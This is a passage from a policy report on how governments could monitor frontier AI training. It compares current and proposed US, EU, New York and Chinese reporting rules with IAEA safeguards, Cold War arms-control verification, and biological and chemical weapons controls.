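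New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated as a condition of signing it in December 2025. But it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public, rather than the training of models. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if its generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the company does this before launch, testing its training data and the model's answers largely for content that the state prohibits. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory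 could train a very large model for internal use without making this filing.

### The American reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came closest to monitoring the building of models under President Biden. His October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The company had to describe the training, how it protected the model weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

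The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report. It covered clusters with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. The government could therefore have compared developers' reports with those of cluster owners.

In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to disclose any covered training run or cluster under way or planned within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The scheme would have relied on companies' own answers, without routine inspection of their data centres. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

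### Voluntary review before release

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary federal review of frontier models. Officials presented the details to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish them. Outsiders know about them only from leaks and briefings, which Nolan (2026) collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

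A developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want a version as close to launch as possible, not an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified. The framework appears not to cover models with published weights, including those from the Chinese developers that most worry US officials.

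While the government reviews a model, the company must reportedly keep it in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use of it. This would restrict internal use for up to a month, although the company might have used the model for much longer before the review.

Groups with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit that favours stronger rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models to theirs.

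The review is officially not a licence. The June order says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The centre argues that events soon made that statement hard to believe.

On 12 June the Department of Commerce used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. The department lifted the order on 30 June after private negotiations. Five Democratic senators describe these events in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accept that officials may have had real security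 concerns but argue that unpredictable, unpublished standards will push customers towards Chinese models.

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release. A company in that position could reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary request was risky. That pressure may make developers more willing to submit their models for review, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the reviews are good.

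### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

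The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

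The companies choose and pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or leave a major risk out of the audit's scope, and still keep its promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter professional standards, but the omissions are clear from the accord itself. METR's study of Anthropic, in which the company could redact the evidence, shows how much depends on the terms that the company and the evaluator agree beforehand.

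The administration regards self-regulation as the point of the accord. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations.

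A voluntary accord can start within weeks, whereas the EU took years to pass and phase in its law. But the companies most likely to keep to an accord are those that would have been careful without one, and the government has no agreed way to deal with a company that breaks its promises.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress want binding rules. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a House bill from July that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan and others. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. A Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets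 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Obernolte's bill copies much of California's law, including the quarterly summaries on internal use, and adds three layers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, must publish a report at release and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years, must also register and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" one, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organisation that the Department of Commerce has licensed.

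Under the registration rule, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering. To register, it has to give only its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The government would therefore learn which companies build frontier models, but nothing about any particular training run.

The licensed verifier would see much more, because it could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Its work would also cover models in internal use. At least every six months it would report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

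The bill also addresses several of the problems Desai raises. The annual compliance auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. A verification organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and can lose its licence if it stops being independent or its methods become obsolete. The public version of its report may leave out trade secrets, but the government can see the full text. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, whereas in the EU the Commission appoints the evaluator.

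Another weakness is that the department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, dangerous models may come to need less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

### How early would anyone find out?

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Training starts in January 2027 and ends in early April. The company uses the model internally from May and releases it in the US and the EU in September.

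The AI Office should receive a notice by January, because the company knew when it reserved the chips that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP. California might learn something between May and August, when the company's next quarterly summary on internal use is due. The federal government might see the model in August if the company volunteers it. The public gets a report in September. An auditor hired under the accord could look at the company's safety controls at any time, or not until after the release.

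Under the revoked American rule, the Department of Commerce would have learned of the run in 2026, during planning. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer's verifier could ask about the model during training and would have to report at least once before September.

Most of the rules now in force require developers to report on a model only near its release. The main exception is a single notice to the EU, which includes the company's own estimate of its compute. The company has no routine duty to tell the EU's AI Office how training is going, what the unreleased model can do or how staff are using it. The office can ask, but it has to know what to ask about, and the company may reply that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models.

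## How have nuclear safeguards and arms treaties checked what states build?

Nuclear inspectors have done two different jobs, which proposals for AI often treat as a single practice. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), separates safeguards from arms-control verification. Under safeguards, the IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Under an arms treaty, rival states agree on limits and each checks whether the other keeps to them. Panda and McKeon observe that people who write about AI usually apply the safeguards model to compute inside one country. A limit on training runs agreed between the US and China would be closer to an arms treaty.

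Safeguards have mostly failed where inspectors could not go, while arms treaties have mostly ended because a government no longer wanted them.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Each state keeps its own accounts and declares its material and facilities to the IAEA. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, routine inspections verify these declarations, and ad hoc inspections check the state's first report and any later changes. The IAEA can also call for a special inspection if it considers the state's information inadequate.

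Most of the work is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator and the inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 60 kg and finds 78 kg at the next stocktake. It should have 80 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly inaccurate, or someone may have taken it.

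Inspectors can easily account for the nuclear material at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that they can count. This is harder at plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, because the material has to be measured and every measurement has some error. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, enough for several bombs.

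Seals and cameras cover part of this gap. An inspector closes a measured container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and cameras record the room between visits. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing odd, the inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, they have to start again from the operator's records and fresh measurements.

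The IAEA sets its targets in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Each material also has a timeliness goal, the time within which inspectors aim to notice that that amount has gone missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
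| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals for detection time are shortest for material that a state could turn into a weapon within weeks. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment first, so inspectors have longer. Some critics, notably the physicist Thomas Cochran, have argued that the 8 kg target for plutonium is too lenient because a skilled designer needs much less.

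In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. The safeguards department has fewer than 1,000 staff, about 300 of them inspectors. Its regular budget has been roughly €150 million a year, which is small by the standards of the AI industry and would buy around 5,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices.

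### Inspecting a plant before it opens

Design information verification is the IAEA's check that an operator builds and runs a plant according to its declared plans. Inspectors compare the drawings with what they see on site to confirm that the plans are correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant. For example, they look for an extra pipe that could carry material around the measuring point. This is much easier before builders pour the concrete, so it matters a great deal when the state hands over its plans.

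The original rule, known as Code 3.1, required a state to provide design information for a new facility 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. A state could therefore legally spend years building an enrichment plant without telling anyone. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA introduced modified Code 3.1, which requires design information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the new version in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. The IAEA maintains that no state can make that change on its own.

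The same rule could apply to data centres. If companies had to submit plans when they decided to build, inspectors could check the power supply against the declared number of chips and install meters before the chips arrived. The EU's notification duty has similar timing, but it covers the training run, not the data centre.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found all the declared reactor fuel there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment at secret sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

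Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's programme. When the US-led coalition began bombing in January 1991, its planners knew of only a few of the nuclear sites that inspectors later identified. The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and an Iraqi defector described the work. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them in the 1940s, and most experts considered them obsolete.

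After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came about every six months, so the programme might have made considerable progress between two visits if the Gulf War had not stopped it.

In North Korea, the inspectors themselves found the first proof that the country's declaration was false. It had declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory with cloth and analysed the dust. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations over several years.

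American satellite photographs then showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared and had tried to disguise. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors had proved that the declaration was false, but they never found out how much plutonium was missing. An agreement with the United States froze the main reactor from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea among the agency's aims.

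### Wider access under the Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that checking declared material was not enough. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. A site can protect commercial secrets through managed access, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the inspectors' question.

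The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA reach a stronger conclusion about a state, though it does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA can say only that the state's declared material has stayed in peaceful use, while the protocol lets it also try to establish that the state has no undeclared material. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which reprints an IAEA summary, shows how demanding this is. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, the IAEA reached the stronger conclusion for 75. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared material or activities.

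States can refuse an Additional Protocol. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, told the IAEA board in 2026 that these protocols are "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material, yet a planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include one. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, nevertheless called the agreement's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Non-proliferation experts also object that the deal does not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium.

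The US-Saudi nuclear deal allows inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice makes it harder to hide evidence at a declared plant before inspectors arrive. It would not have helped inspectors in Iraq, where most of the secret work was done outside the declared plants.

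### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran could argue that it had not yet broken the rule for reporting new plants, because the old version of that rule, Code 3.1, still applied and Iran had not brought nuclear material into the plant. Inspectors visited in February 2003. Later analysis of their samples found traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had come with second-hand equipment. The IAEA took years to interpret the samples, but it judged that much of the contamination did match equipment from Pakistan.

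The next plant was inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time when Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009. Days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence. Iran again relied on the old Code 3.1 to argue that it had not reported the plant late.

Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants and let them monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran cut back the extra monitoring in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, so well before the attacks of 2025, the IAEA had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

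In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board called the step "long overdue" after more than five years without credible explanations from Iran. On 12 June Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the visit never took place. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) shows that eight months later the agency still did not know precisely where the plant was or whether it contained uranium.

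The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in August. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites, including the damaged ones, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November. By late February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction. It had not let them into any of the damaged facilities.

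The main worry is a stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that it amounted to 440.9 kg just before the attacks (Kelly (2026), *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about this stock for a year and a half.

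Satellite images have been a poor substitute for access. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA said it could not confirm the purpose of activity at damaged sites without visiting them.

Each side blames the other for the gap. Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of threats. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran was in dispute with the inspectors long before the bombing, so his argument explains only part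 of the problem. But a state that fears further attacks has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. Governments might hesitate to disclose the location of large data centres for the same reason.

An interim accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026 did not settle whether inspectors would be admitted. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them. Two days later, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that the accord required inspections and that his staff would first check whether their seals were intact. By November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

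### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir el-Zour. Syria cleared the ruins and built over them. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence identifying the building as a nuclear reactor. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, that June, and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria denied it and refused the inspectors further access.

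The case was still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026 the new authorities led inspectors to Deir el-Zour and a second, undisclosed location. The IAEA then confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor under Assad, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Grossi described the reactor as nearly complete. The board closed the case on 9 September, 19 years after the bombing, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*.

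The first public signs of Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor, and the discovery of Iraq's enrichment programme, came from opposition groups, defectors, foreign intelligence and a war, not from routine inspections. Inspectors did turn suspicions into evidence that other governments could accept, and in North Korea they themselves caught a false declaration.

These cases may make safeguards look weaker than they are, because nobody can count the bomb programmes that inspection discouraged. All four governments did much of their forbidden work at secret sites, which are expensive to build and hard to hide for ever. Without inspections, they might have used their declared plants instead.

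### Three inspections or seven

Inspection carried an additional danger for the Cold War rivals because any inspector could be a spy. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted some inspections of suspicious events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

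They never agreed on a number, and they disagreed on other points too. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles. Each side monitored the other through its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, without inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. From satellite images, they could count missile silos and submarines under construction but not the warheads inside a missile, so the early treaties limited launchers.

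### At the factory gate and the missile base

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further by eliminating all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy them. Making sure that neither side built new ones was harder. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still produced the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage.

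American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for 13 years. They monitored the gate around the clock, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and, in some cases, X-rayed the cargo. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. Neither group had free access to the factory it monitored. Inspectors could count chips at AI chip factories in the same way, without seeing how the chips are made.

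At missile bases, the inspectors needed another way to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Specialists developed a detector to measure this difference with little disruption to the base (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. From 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and no inspectors were in place to help settle the dispute. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

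The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 allowed on-site inspections of long-range nuclear forces. Its successor, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each from 2018 and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year and gave each missile a unique identifier. At a base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The hosts covered the warheads first so that the inspectors could count them but not see what they looked like.

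Inspectors could check only a small sample of missiles, but the host did not know in advance which ones they would choose. If 10 of the 100 missiles at a base carried an extra warhead, a single check would have a 10 per cent chance of catching one. Ten independent checks would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of catching at least one. A government planning to cheat on a large scale would therefore run a serious risk of discovery.

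### Testing the methods together

Some of these methods needed a trial before either side would trust them. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it went unratified for years, partly because the United States doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened would show the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismographs, which were less intrusive.

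In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. The tests took place in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments then negotiated detailed rules that included both methods, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Panda and McKeon conclude that technical work on AI verification should begin now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Two governments could run a similar experiment with AI by each letting the other test monitoring equipment on a small cluster running harmless work.

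The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on distant sensors. Its monitoring network has more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles or gases. It registered all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the small first one. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network runs anyway, but the treaty's on-site inspections cannot take place until it does.

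A training run produces no signal comparable to that of an underground nuclear explosion. A global network of remote sensors could help find large data centres, but it would reveal much less about the work inside them.

### After New START

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American concern that the US arsenal was too small given China's nuclear build-up. The 2026 conference to review the NPT also ended without agreement.

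The United States and Russia can still monitor each other's silos, submarines and bomber bases by satellite, but they have lost the data exchanges and the right to look under a missile's nose cone. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), Russia, the United States and China are all seeking to increase their deployed arsenals. With less information about one another, they are more likely to plan for the worst case.

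The verification methods still worked. Panda and McKeon conclude that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although a lack of suitable technology has sometimes limited it. They expect the same for AI.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Plutonium is in some ways well suited to inspection. It emits radiation that detectors can pick up, leaves particles that are hard to clean away, and has few civilian uses apart from reactor fuel. AI chips emit no telltale radiation, and companies use them for everything from drug research to customer service. Inspectors who entered a data centre a year after a forbidden training run would find the same chips as before, and they might find no sign of the run unless the operator had kept its records.

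Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. There is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. This is a strong objection to treaties that would limit what a model can do, but a weaker one to limits on chips or compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity they use.

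Other critics reject the nuclear model because AI has so many uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed for a general-purpose technology. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar point in an essay published by NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas countries compete in AI over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors could count the first two of those inputs, which are physical. The main difficulty is that they would learn less about a threat from counting chips than from counting missiles, because the number of chips doesn't show what the owner does with them.

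Panda and Christopher David LaRoche set out their own doubts about the analogy in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes their argument that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a transformative capability that anyone can use and improve. No government has ever sold nuclear weapons to the public, whereas AI companies routinely release powerful models, and some publish the weights. Once weights are public, inspectors have no stock of material to guard. The objection applies most to controlling the spread of finished models, and much less to monitoring training runs.

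Advanced chips are often compared to enriched uranium because both are scarce and very hard to make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Governments could therefore offer access to chips in return for accepting inspection, much as the NPT offers help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield acknowledges that this approach, like Shavit's framework, depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute.

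Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. They are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so a correct count has no measurement error. Accounting for how the chips are used is more like measuring the liquid in a reprocessing plant. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and its logs leave 1 per cent of their work unexplained. If the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, the unexplained work would total about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

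The IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but compute thresholds go out of date as algorithms improve. Monthly visits may also be too infrequent for AI, since a large cluster could finish a frontier training run between two of them. Inspectors who arrived afterwards could still examine the logs, but the company might already have copied the weights elsewhere.

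The division between declared and undeclared activity carries over to AI more easily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for undeclared uses of compute both in unexplained work at known data centres and in unreported data centres. Iraq hid nuclear work in both ways, in secret buildings at an inspected site and at secret sites elsewhere. The paper also suggests that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear safeguards do. North Korea and Iran show that refusal is informative but can leave the most important question unanswered for years.

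Governments might also have less reason to accept limits on AI than on nuclear weapons. Daley notes that some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and mutual vulnerability, because neither side could expect to win a nuclear war. If a country believed that a lead in AI could give it lasting dominance, it would have little reason to warn its rivals. He considers a more modest agreement plausible, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them, giving each some warning of what the other was building. Even this would raise the problem of 1963, because any access good enough to reassure one side could also expose the other's secrets. Better AI tools for analysing the data would help inspectors detect cheating, but would also help them infer things they were never meant to learn.

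The argument over the nuclear analogy also affects where governments should start. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than building international frameworks. Nuclear safeguards also rely on domestic rules, because IAEA inspectors start from each state's own accounts of its nuclear material.

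## What do biological and chemical controls show?

Brewers and vaccine makers use fermenters that could also grow anthrax bacteria. Triethanolamine, an ingredient of some shampoos, is a starting material for nitrogen mustard gas, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Biology and chemistry are closer to AI than plutonium is, in that most of what a weapons maker needs is already in ordinary industrial use. Two treaties ban the weapons but let the industries operate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the OPCW inspects about 200 industrial plants a year to check that states comply.

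### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a weapons plant. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

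The negotiators left inspections out for several reasons. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. American and British officials doubted that inspections would work anyway, because a small laboratory can keep a starter culture and grow large amounts from it later. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. American officials therefore thought they risked little by signing a treaty they couldn't verify.

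The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes and factories did real pharmaceutical work as well as weapons work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

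Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. By then they knew what to look for, and they saw equipment that made little sense in a civilian institute, such as chambers for testing explosions. Their hosts denied everything, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Further visits stopped within a few years, and Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

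### Iraq's missing growth medium

UN inspectors had much more success in Iraq, though they had powers that no treaty body has. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, that could go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq first told UNSCOM that it had never had a biological weapons programme, then admitted to a little defensive research.

The inspectors made progress by studying what Iraq had bought. Suppliers' records showed that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient powder in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals. But the hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the powder keeps for only a few years. About 17 tonnes were missing. The inspectors also doubted Iraq's claim that Al Hakam, an isolated and heavily guarded plant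 in the desert, had been built to make animal feed.

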